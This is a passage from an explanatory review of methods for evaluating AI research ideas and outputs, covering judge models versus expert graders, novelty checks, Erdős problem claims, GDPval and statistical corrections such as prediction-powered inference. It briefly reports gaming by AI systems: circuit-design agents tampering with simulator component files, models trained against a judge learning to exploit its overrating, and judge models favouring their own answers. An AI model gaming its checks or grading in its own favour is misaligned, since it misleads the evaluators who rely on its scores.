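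Six models then read the same earlier work and proposed five questions each. Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked every question from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap, and for non-obviousness. A 0 for non-obviousness means any reader would propose the question as the next experiment, and a 3 means nothing in the earlier papers suggests it. When the judges marked each question on its own, the best of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 2.08 for non-obviousness, compared with 1.55 for the authors' questions.

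The judges favoured the models more when they saw the questions side by side. Gemini scored at least one of GPT-5.5's five questions above the authors' for non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases when it scored them separately, and in 79.3% when it scored them together.

Two human experts took the opposite view. In 50 cases, they compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions and rated non-obviousness on the same scale, without knowing which was which.

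| Rater | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

### How much the 50 comparisons prove

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, while Expert 1 and Gemini agreed in only 22%. Much of that difference comes from the raters' overall preferences. Expert 1 usually chose the authors and Gemini usually chose GPT-5.5, so they would have agreed about 19% of the time even if each had chosen at random in the proportions above. Kappa, calculated from the published percentages, removes this effect:

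| Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |

The judges' choices were therefore almost no help in predicting which particular questions an expert would prefer. The experts' choices were also little help in predicting each other's, and with only 50 cases, even their kappa of 0.21 could be due to chance. The clearest human result is Expert 1's strong preference for the authors' questions. Expert 2 preferred the authors' question 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

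The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is also weaker than it looks, because they compared five of its questions with only one from the authors. If a judge marked all six at random, with no ties, one of GPT-5.5's questions would come top in 83% of cases and the authors' question in 17%. DeepSeek ranked the authors' question top in 18% of the 50 cases, about what random marking would produce. Gemini did so in 8%, so it probably did have some preference for GPT-5.5. The experts compared only two questions at a time, so random choices would have favoured the authors' question in 50% of cases.

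The raters may also have compared the questions with different bodies of earlier work. Sinhahajari and colleagues told the judges to consider only the background papers supplied, and half of the benchmark's questions come with just one. An expert can't forget the rest of the field, so they might well find a question obvious even if it is new relative to that one paper.

The questions from highly cited papers had some advantages too. An expert in the field might have recognised the papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the questions down, had access to the research results. Gemini also served later as a judge, though it evidently did not favour its own wording.

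So the study is good evidence that these judges could not stand in for these experts, but weak evidence about how novel GPT-5.5's questions were. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gives another reason to doubt judge models on novelty. It cites earlier findings that model-written paper reviews concentrate on technical validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do.

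### Narrowness

The experts remarked that many of the generated questions were narrow. They had the form of a research gap but stayed very close to the paper they came from. Suppose a paper describes a robot that uses a camera to fold towels. The question "How does the robot's success rate depend on the resolution of its camera?" is narrow because it is only about that robot. "How can a robot learn to fold cloth it has never seen?" could come from the same paper, but it would also interest people who had never read it.

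Sinhahajari and colleagues first looked for narrowness with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Narrow questions should be highly similar to their source, but the models' questions were less similar to it than the authors' questions were. For questions with a single background paper, the authors' questions had an average similarity of 0.61 to that paper's contributions, while the averages for the six models were between 0.55 and 0.60. A second embedding program also placed the authors' questions closest.

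This is probably because embeddings mostly capture subject matter, whereas a question is narrow if it depends on one paper's method or results. The question about unfamiliar cloth has the same subject as the towel paper, robots folding fabric. The question about resolution is partly about cameras, so an embedding could easily place it further from the paper, even though the question makes no sense without the paper.

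Asking the judge models directly worked better. They marked each question for "source-boundedness" from 0 (concerns a broader problem) to 3 (directly studies or modifies the paper's own method). In side-by-side marking, Gemini rated even the least source-bound of GPT-5.5's five questions as more source-bound than the authors' question in 76% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 60%. This result is more convincing than the novelty scores because GPT-5.5 did worse despite having five chances.

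Whether narrowness explains the experts' preferences is less clear. In the 50 cases, the question that Gemini and DeepSeek judged less source-bound matched Expert 1's choice for non-obviousness 72% and 76% of the time, respectively. Always choosing the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases, though the researchers describe the models' agreement with Expert 1 as strong. The models matched Expert 2 in 46% and 50% of cases, also less often than always choosing the authors' question (56%).

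The prompt probably caused some of the narrowness, since it asked for specific, answerable questions based directly on gaps in the papers. When the researchers loosened these instructions for Gemini, the average source-boundedness of its best questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as the authors', but the judge's originality marks also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90. In another 50 comparisons, the experts still preferred the authors' questions, by 62% to 24% and 56% to 36%. A developer who trained a model to get high novelty marks from this judge might therefore end up with narrower questions, roughly the opposite of what the experts wanted.

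### A short list of earlier attempts

A judge model did much better in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which studied AI agents in ten machine learning competitions on Kaggle. An agent made up to ten attempts per run, each ending when its code produced a valid score. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 for how much the approach differed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. Changing the learning rate, which controls how quickly a model adjusts during training, counts as routine. Replacing a single model with a well-tested combination of several scores higher.

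GPT-5 rated the attempts on the same scale, with the plan and code of every earlier attempt in its prompt. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.732 with the human ratings. The best embedding measure, the distance to the most similar earlier attempt, reached 0.637. GPT-5 did not favour longer attempts or its own.

The task was easier than judging research questions, mainly because the judge could compare each new attempt with all the earlier ones, of which there were at most nine. The annotators used the same short list, whereas the experts in RQ-Bench knew a whole field that the judges were told to ignore. Attempts in a run also differ in obvious ways, since some only adjust a setting and others start again with a new method, while every model in RQ-Bench was trying to write a novel question.

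This simplicity requires a modest definition of novelty. The definition resembles Boden's psychological creativity but leaves out everything the agent learned in training, so an agent that copies a method from a textbook gets credit for novelty the first time it uses the method in a run.

Bhushan and colleagues also measured the novelty of an agent's approach relative to public human solutions, of which each competition had between 877 and 3,747. These were too many to fit in a prompt, so a program used embeddings to retrieve the nearest ones, and GPT-5 compared the agent's approach with those. The human ratings did not cover this comparison, so the correlation of 0.732 doesn't show that it works. If the embedding search misses an equivalent solution, GPT-5 can't compare the agent's approach with it and may call the approach new.

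By this measure, GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 for novelty, compared with 0.74 for solutions by human gold medallists. But only 21% of GPT-5's runs performed well enough for any medal. The researchers also scored solutions that agents had written for a different competition, and these averaged 2.39. Because a solution can easily score high on novelty by solving the wrong problem, its usefulness needs to be measured too. Kaggle does this automatically, because a program can score each solution on held-back data.

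### Ideas before and after an experiment

Finding out whether a research idea is useful usually requires doing the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers from 1 to 10. In an earlier study, other reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone had carried them out.

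| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before the experiments, but slightly lower afterwards. The final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so it could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated, so the reviewers' early scores were poor predictors of their later ones.

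The written reviews help explain this. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they saw that one method barely improved on a simple prompt and that another used a lot of computing power. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, which hardly anyone had mentioned when reading the proposals.

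Changes to the experiments may have caused part of the fall. Six AI ideas had included studies with human participants, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these studies with automatic evaluation to save time and money. But leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because an experiment can't change what other people had done before it. The details may have made some ideas look more familiar. Disappointing results may instead have lowered every score, which would fit the strong correlation between the overall score after execution and all the others. If so, at least one of the two novelty scores partly measured how promising the idea seemed.

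### Whether outcomes are a better standard

Outcomes are clearly a better measure of effectiveness than opinions about a proposal. If a method is supposed to make a model more accurate, researchers can measure the accuracy instead of relying on a reviewer's enthusiasm. But an outcome depends on more than the idea. Only one person carried out each idea in the study, and that person might have made a mistake or been unusually good at fixing problems. Most of the final scores were also still opinions, though better-informed ones.

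How well a method performs doesn't show whether it is new. A method from 2015 may beat a new one, and a new idea that fails at first may succeed once somebody improves it. A benchmark that rewarded only measured success would favour small, reliable improvements, such as a slightly better motor for a drone.

They are also expensive. The researchers in the study spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, their pay came to $2,660, and reviews brought the total to nearly $2,900 before computing costs. At the $200 an hour that Edwards and colleagues assumed for design experts, the labour would have cost more than $20,000 per idea. Testing 1,000 ideas would take about 103,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. Coding agents could now do much of this work for ideas that need only software, but they would not shorten a two-year drug trial.

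### Predicting which idea will work

A cheaper approach is to train a model on past outcomes to predict new ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and had a model predict which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was too recent to be in its training data.

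The trained system was right on 77% of the pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. A model that guessed separately each time would have to be right twice, so it would score 25%. A model that made one random choice per pair and kept it would score 50%. The untrained GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which the researchers call no better than guessing, but that is true only for the second kind of guessing.

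On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is quite uncertain.

New methods in published papers usually beat the older ones they are compared with, so a system could score well by choosing whichever sounded newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on which method was newer. They also tested the system on 33 pairs, each matching an unpublished idea from the execution study with a standard method. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

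*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) did something similar with a much smaller model, using results from public leaderboards. The model also scored about 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without this training. But the training data covered only language processing, and on other topics, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the model fell to 46%, level with GPT-5. That is still better than making a fresh guess each time, but a model used to score a benchmark covering several sciences would need training on outcomes from each.

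The small model's explanations were weaker than its predictions and, as with the architecture decisions, a correct choice did not guarantee a sound rationale. Mule and colleagues rewarded some versions for correct answers and for setting out their reasoning in the right format. One version stopped producing reasons. Another version's explanation was sometimes that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

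### Correct answers that were already in print

A proof can show that a mathematical answer is correct, but not that it is new. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Futurism's *Do the Math* reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. The Decoder explained that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

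Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke later described the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list ten problems for which GPT-5 found a published solution and ten for which it found partial progress. None of this was new mathematics, but it was useful research assistance because GPT-5 found ten answers that the person who maintains the problem list had missed.

Google DeepMind was more careful. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. The agent checked its own answers and kept 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

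| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct, and the agent had found a published solution | 5 |
| Correct, but the researchers later found a published solution | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

The 50 answers in the second row solved a problem that somebody had misstated or that the agent had misread. A proof checker can't detect these errors, because it would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. It can't separate the last three rows either, because a proof is equally valid whether or not anyone has published it.

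The slowest part of the project was checking whether the answers were already known and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one point the researchers had nine solutions that seemed new, but further searching and advice from outside experts reduced the number to five. Of those, three solved only part of a problem, another followed immediately from published results, and the researchers thought none of the five deserved its own paper.

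The known solutions were in places where few people would look. The answer to one problem was a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently did not realise that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. The log showed no sign of copying, but the agent could have absorbed a solution in training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

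AI has since done much more than solve neglected problems. Bhushan and colleagues mention that in August 2026 OpenAI announced substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Novelty is fairly easy to establish for a famous problem, because specialists would have heard about a solution. It is hardest to establish for obscure problems, which are also the ones a benchmark can supply in large numbers.

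Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses open problems as a benchmark so that a model has no complete solution to copy. This is a good precaution as long as the problems really are open. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can still be hard to judge how much of a solution is new and how much recombines known results.

*Bolzano* (2026) describes a promising way to check results produced in bulk. Its AI system made 3,800 attempts at questions from research papers and found a few hundred solutions, which its developers sent to the people who wrote those papers. They are unusually likely to know whether anyone has already answered their questions. But this check uses expert time, which automatic scoring is supposed to save.

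### A finding that matched another team's work

A literature search can't find unpublished work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents at its biology lab had found a strange DNA pattern in viral genomes. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) compared the discovery to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

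The controversy is about whether the AI made the discovery independently. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work by a team there that had been sharing its research with Claude.

Two groups can easily find the same thing independently, especially if both search public databases. Checking whether that happened here would require records of what the agents read, what instructions they had and when the Copenhagen team reached its result, not just the finding itself. If the team had not yet published its result, a benchmark that compared the finding only with published papers could reasonably have scored it as new, even if Anthropic was not the first to make it.

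### What a literature search can establish

A single matching paper shows that an idea is not new. Machines are increasingly good at finding such papers, as GPT-5 did for the Erdős problems, so much of this work can be automated. A person or a judge model still has to confirm that the paper contains the same idea and not just a similar one.

Finding no match is weaker evidence, and its strength depends partly on how many of the ideas were old to begin with. Suppose a search recognises 80% of old ideas and never mistakes a new one for an old one. The table shows what happens to 100 ideas in two invented cases:

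| | 40 old ideas | 90 old ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Old ideas found | 32 | 72 |
| Old ideas missed | 8 | 18 |
| New ideas | 60 | 10 |
| Share of unmatched ideas that are new | 60 / 68 = 88% | 10 / 28 = 36% |

Of the 13 DeepMind answers that solved the intended problem, at least eight were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their count of new solutions as an upper bound, because later literature searches can only lower it.

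Testers can estimate how often their search misses old ideas by having specialists restate a few hundred published ideas in different terms, then counting how often the search finds the original. The sample should include some ideas that appear only as a remark or a special case in a longer paper, since an easy sample would make the search look better than it is. The test can't cover unpublished work, so testers who base a score on the search should name the databases and the date, and claim only that the search found no earlier version there.

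## Combining a few expert grades with many machine grades

A tester can have a judge model grade every answer and experts grade a random sample, then use the sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is and correct it. This removes the judge's bias from the average, but it saves fewer expert grades than one might hope. For the strongest models, it usually can't halve the number needed.

### GDPval's two graders

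OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on professional work and uses both expert and machine graders. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, and supplied their own finished work for comparison. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with the human's, without being told which was which, and decided whether the model's was better, worse or as good.

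Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For the main results, each model did all 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

The automated grader, based on GPT-5, makes the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't, so a grader that called everything a tie would get at least 50%. The automated grader's margin above 50% was about three quarters of the experts' margin. It did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models tending to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader had no internet access or could run only Python.

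In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI described the grader as less reliable than experts and said it was not using the grader to replace them. OpenAI offered the grader to other researchers as an experimental service. That service has apparently closed, since OpenAI no longer accepts grading requests, according to the documentation for EvalScope's *GDPval*, a third-party version of the test. The rubrics and the professionals' work are still public, so anyone can build their own grader.

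Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares the work of different AI models using a panel of judge models and, despite its name, no expert grades. It turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A ten-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons, and each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. Those margins presumably account for the limited number of comparisons but not for any bias the judges share.

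A single judge can be heavily biased. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, another independent version, ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and got an average score of 47.3% from OpenAI's automated grader. The official leaderboard, which is based on expert grades, showed 34.6%, even with ties counted as wins. The two runs used different tools, which could explain some of the gap, but the automated grader was also GPT-5, so the model was grading its own output.

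### Correcting the judge's average

The standard way to remove such a bias is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. It has three steps:

1. The judge model grades every answer.
2. Experts grade a random sample of the same answers.
3. The tester calculates how much higher or lower the judge's grades are than the experts' on the sample, and adjusts the judge's overall average by that amount.

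Suppose a machine judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 7.2 out of 10. On a random sample of 100 of those answers, the judge's average is 7.0 and the experts' is 5.9, so the judge's grades are 1.1 points too high on average. The corrected average for all 1,000 is 7.2 − 1.1 = 6.1.

The tester could instead have ignored the judge and reported the experts' 5.9. The corrected figure is 0.2 higher because the judge gave the sample 0.2 less than the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse answers than usual. How far to trust that suggestion depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the experts'. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

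corrected average = 5.9 + λ × (7.2 − 7.0)

Setting λ = 1 gives 6.1 as before, and λ = 0 gives the experts' 5.9. Any fixed λ is right on average, because a random sample is as likely to be better than the full set as worse. But the choice of λ affects the variance, which measures how much the result would change from one random sample to another.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give the variance for the best choice of λ in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. As a share of the variance with expert grades alone, it simplifies to

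1 − r² × N / (N + n)

where r is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' grades, n is the number of answers with expert grades and N is the number without. In the example, n is 100 and N is 900. The table compares the best λ with λ = 1, assuming that the judge's grades are as spread out as the experts'. The last column shows how many expert grades alone would give the same precision as the best λ.

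| r | Change in variance, λ = 1 | Change in variance, best λ | Equivalent expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +45% | −6% | 106 |
| 0.50 | 0% | −23% | 129 |
| 0.73 | −41% | −48% | 192 |
| 0.90 | −72% | −73% | 369 |

GPT-5 reached a rank correlation of about 0.73 when it rated the novelty of machine learning attempts against a short list of earlier ones. On the creativity of milk frothers, o3 reached about 0.25 with one of the experts. Rank correlations are only a rough guide to r. In the first case, the judge's 1,000 grades are worth about 92 extra expert grades. In the second, they are worth six, and a tester who used the simple correction with λ = 1 would have done better without the judge.

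Cutting the variance by 48% narrows the margin of error by only 28%, because the margin depends on the square root of the variance. If the experts' grades have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% margin around the average is 0.39 points with 100 expert grades alone and 0.28 with the machine grades included. Further machine grades soon add little. Increasing the number of answers from 1,000 to 10,000, with the same 100 expert grades, raises the reduction in variance at r = 0.73 from 48% to 53%.

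A very small expert sample causes another problem, because the tester has to estimate the best λ from it. *No Free Lunch* (2025) works out when using the judge improves the estimate, for grades that follow a bell curve. If the tester uses the same n expert grades to choose λ and make the correction, the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' has to be greater than 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 for 100 expert grades but 0.35 for ten, so with ten expert grades and a correlation of 0.25, using the judge makes the estimate worse.

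Disagreement between experts also limits the savings. For the frothers, even the grades of a machine judge that perfectly predicted the experts' average rating would have correlated at only about 0.49 with one expert's creativity ratings. If one expert graded each sketch in the sample, using that judge would reduce the variance by only 22%. Most of the remaining variance would come from which expert graded which sketch, and adding machine grades would not remove it.

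### A separate correction for each model

The correction of 1.1 points applies only to the model whose answers the experts graded. The judge might score another model's answers too high by a larger margin, especially its own. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judge models compared medical answers that clinical specialists had already compared. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about which AI model was best, but not about how the others ranked. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rank correlation with the specialists was −0.20. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would not remove that advantage.

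A leaderboard of 20 models would therefore need 20 expert samples, or 2,000 grades if each sample has 100. The organisers would have to collect them over several years, as developers release new models. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions by business executives, notes that organisers gradually lose access to the experts who graded the first models, and that a different group would produce different numbers. The new experts could regrade some old answers to show how much stricter or more lenient they are, but this would take more of their time.

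*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. These rates are how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. But they can also change from one tested model to the next, so reusing rates from an older model is risky.

### The limit on saved expert grades

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much expert grading any such correction can save. For example, if answers are graded pass or fail and experts would pass 90% of a model's answers, a judge that passed every answer unread would agree with them 90% of the time, so even high agreement may mean little.

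The proof covers judges that agree with the experts at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the tested model's pass rate. For these judges, r² can't be more than 0.5, so even with unlimited machine grades, the tester needs at least half as many expert grades as without the judge.

Most such judges save less. If ten of 100 answers are bad and a judge makes ten mistakes, it is most informative when it catches all ten bad answers and wrongly fails ten good ones. In that case r² is 0.44, so 100 expert grades combined with unlimited machine grades are worth about 180 expert grades alone, or 100 / (1 − 0.44). A judge that made ten mistakes but missed some of the bad answers would be less useful, even though it would also agree with the experts 90% of the time.

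Dorner and colleagues interpret the condition to mean that the judge is no better at judging than the tested model is at its task. If a judge marks true-or-false questions by answering them itself, its agreement with the correct marks equals its own accuracy, so the condition holds whenever the judge is less accurate than the model it grades. This is usually the case when a developer releases a new best model, because every older judge is probably weaker in some respects.

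GDPval seems to have reached this point. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the top model's work matched or beat the professionals' in about 74% of comparisons, and LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists an official score of 84.9% from April 2026. The automated grader's agreement was 65.7% on older models and lower on more capable ones. These figures aren't exactly comparable because of the half credit for ties. But if the grader did no better on the newer models, it could save at most about half of the 2,000 hours per model.

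The limit assumes that the tester picks the expert sample at random from all the answers, wants an estimate that is right on average, and doesn't know which questions the judge is likely to get wrong. Sampling separately from easy and hard questions might save a little more. The limit also rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce the number of expert grades to a quarter.

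This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Checking whether a drone can hover for 12 minutes is easier than designing the drone, so a judge may be much more accurate than the model it grades. This is less likely for originality or taste. If Boden was right that AI would find new ideas harder to evaluate than to generate, judge models reduce the need for expert grades least in creative work.

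In practice, the savings were often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and on the chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the judges never cut the number of expert grades by more than half, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

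An uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets those 80 right plus 15 more, and model B gets those 80 right plus 5 more.

| | Correct answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 85 |
| Model B | 85 | 95 |

The judge marks A wrong on the 15 questions where A knows better than the judge, and marks B right on the 15 where B makes the same mistake as the judge. The tester could fix both averages with a random sample of correctly marked answers, but would need a separate sample for each model.

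### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

A machine judge makes more mistakes on some answers than on others, so it makes sense to use experts where the judge is most likely to be wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for this. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence estimate, and the tester accepts only verdicts with confidence above a threshold. The method sets the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the tester chooses, such as 80%.

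In their version, a doubtful case goes from a cheap judge model to a stronger one, not to a person. On part of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with human votes. This cascade of models guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the comparisons. A tester could send the rest to experts.

The guarantee covers how often the accepted verdicts match people's, but not the direction of the errors. With 1,000 comparisons, the judges might decide 800 and disagree with people on up to 160. If all 160 mistakes favoured the same model, its win rate would be 16 percentage points too high. The threshold also comes from past cases, so there is no reason to expect it to work for answers very different from those.

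Dropping the doubtful cases instead of having people judge them would also be a mistake. Dorner and colleagues warn that this introduces a new bias if the machine judge's confidence is related to the quality of the answers. Suppose the judge is confident about 800 familiar ideas and unsure about 200 unusual ones, and experts would pass 50% of the familiar ideas and 80% of the unusual ones. The true pass rate is 56%, but dropping the unusual ideas, which matter most in a test of creativity, lowers the measured rate to 50%.

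A safer design would combine this method with the earlier correction. Experts would grade all 200 doubtful answers and a random sample of the 800 that the judge graded confidently. The tester would use the sample to correct the judge's average for the 800, then combine the two groups' averages, weighted by group size. This takes more expert time than escalation alone, but it would reveal one-sided errors among the confident verdicts.

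### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Calderon and colleagues, offers a statistical test of whether a model can replace all further human grading. The test needs only a modest set of human labels. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model's labels fit the remaining annotators' labels about as well as the missing person's did. Testers can allow the model a small disadvantage because it costs less. In trials with six models and ten datasets, models could sometimes replace people, depending on the model and the prompt.

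That test was designed for cases where the same people label every item, which is hard to arrange with busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one label per item with the model's. The model passes if agreement in the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human ones. With enough data, a model that meaningfully lowers agreement should pass no more often than a preset error rate, such as 5%. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases tested, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

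A pass means the model is an acceptable substitute for one annotator, which may not mean much if the annotators hardly agree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts per pair. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

But a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would have matched individual experts 72% to 78% of the time, assuming nobody called a tie. The actual judge did so in eight of the ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the 68% could plausibly have been anything from 54% to 80%. The result is a good reason to use this judge alongside experts on similar reports, but not to replace them with it.

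These tests also can't guarantee a fair ranking. A judge could agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still make most of its mistakes in favour of one model. A tester who needs accurate averages should therefore correct them even if the judge has passed.

### What a correction leaves wrong

A corrected average can be accurate even if none of the individual grades are. If a machine judge gave every answer 7.2 and the experts' average on the sample was 6.1, the corrected average would be 6.1, which is a good estimate. But the judge's grades wouldn't help a developer find the ten best ideas out of 1,000.

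The same problem affects groups of answers. Suppose half of a model's stories are ornate and half are plain, and the judge grades the ornate ones 2.2 points too high and the plain ones correctly. Its grades are then 1.1 points too high on average. Subtracting 1.1 from every grade corrects the overall average but leaves the ornate stories 1.1 points too high and the plain ones 1.1 points too low. The tester could correct each group separately, but only after noticing that style affects the judge's errors and collecting enough expert grades for both groups.

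The method also assumes the experts are correct. When reviewers scored untested research ideas, they preferred the AI's ideas, but this preference disappeared after the experiments. Applying the method to the early scores would only have given a more precise estimate of that initial preference.

The expert grades used in the correction have to come from human experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 54 code-quality cases, of which only 15 had human scores. A model calibrated against those 15 labelled the other 39, so, as the paper acknowledges, the judge's agreement with this set is mostly agreement with another model. Using such labels in the correction would leave in any bias the two models share.

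### Training against a judge's score

The discussion so far has assumed that the tested model was not trained on the judge's scores, but developers also use judge models in training. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reward modelling among their uses, in which a model learns to produce more of the kinds of answer that score highly. A correction measured before such training will probably be wrong afterwards, because the model also learns to produce the kinds of answer that the judge mistakenly overrates.

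Even mild selection has this effect. Suppose the model now writes four answers to each question and submits the one scored highest by the earlier judge, which was 1.1 points too generous. If the judge's scores for a question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the submitted answer's score is on average 2.06 points above the mean. The experts' grades rise by only r × 2.06, assuming the same spread, because the highest score is partly due to the judge's error.

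| | Judge's average | With the old correction | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| After selection, r = 0.73 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| After selection, r = 0.25 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

The answers improve in both cases, but the old correction exaggerates the improvement. With the weaker judge, the estimated gain is 2.1 points, while the gain in the experts' grades would be 0.5. Training can optimize for the judge's grades far more strongly than choosing among four answers does. It may also lead the model to answers unlike any in the original sample, and the judge could be much less accurate on those. Some circuit-design agents, for example, learned to tamper with their simulator's component files.

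Optimising with a judge can still produce real gains. Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's work on GDPval by prompting it to check its files, giving it better tools, and using a GPT-5 judge to select the best of four attempts. Its win rate with human graders rose by about 5 percentage points after the prompt changes. This is convincing evidence of improvement because people graded the new work, but it doesn't show how much the judge's selection contributed.

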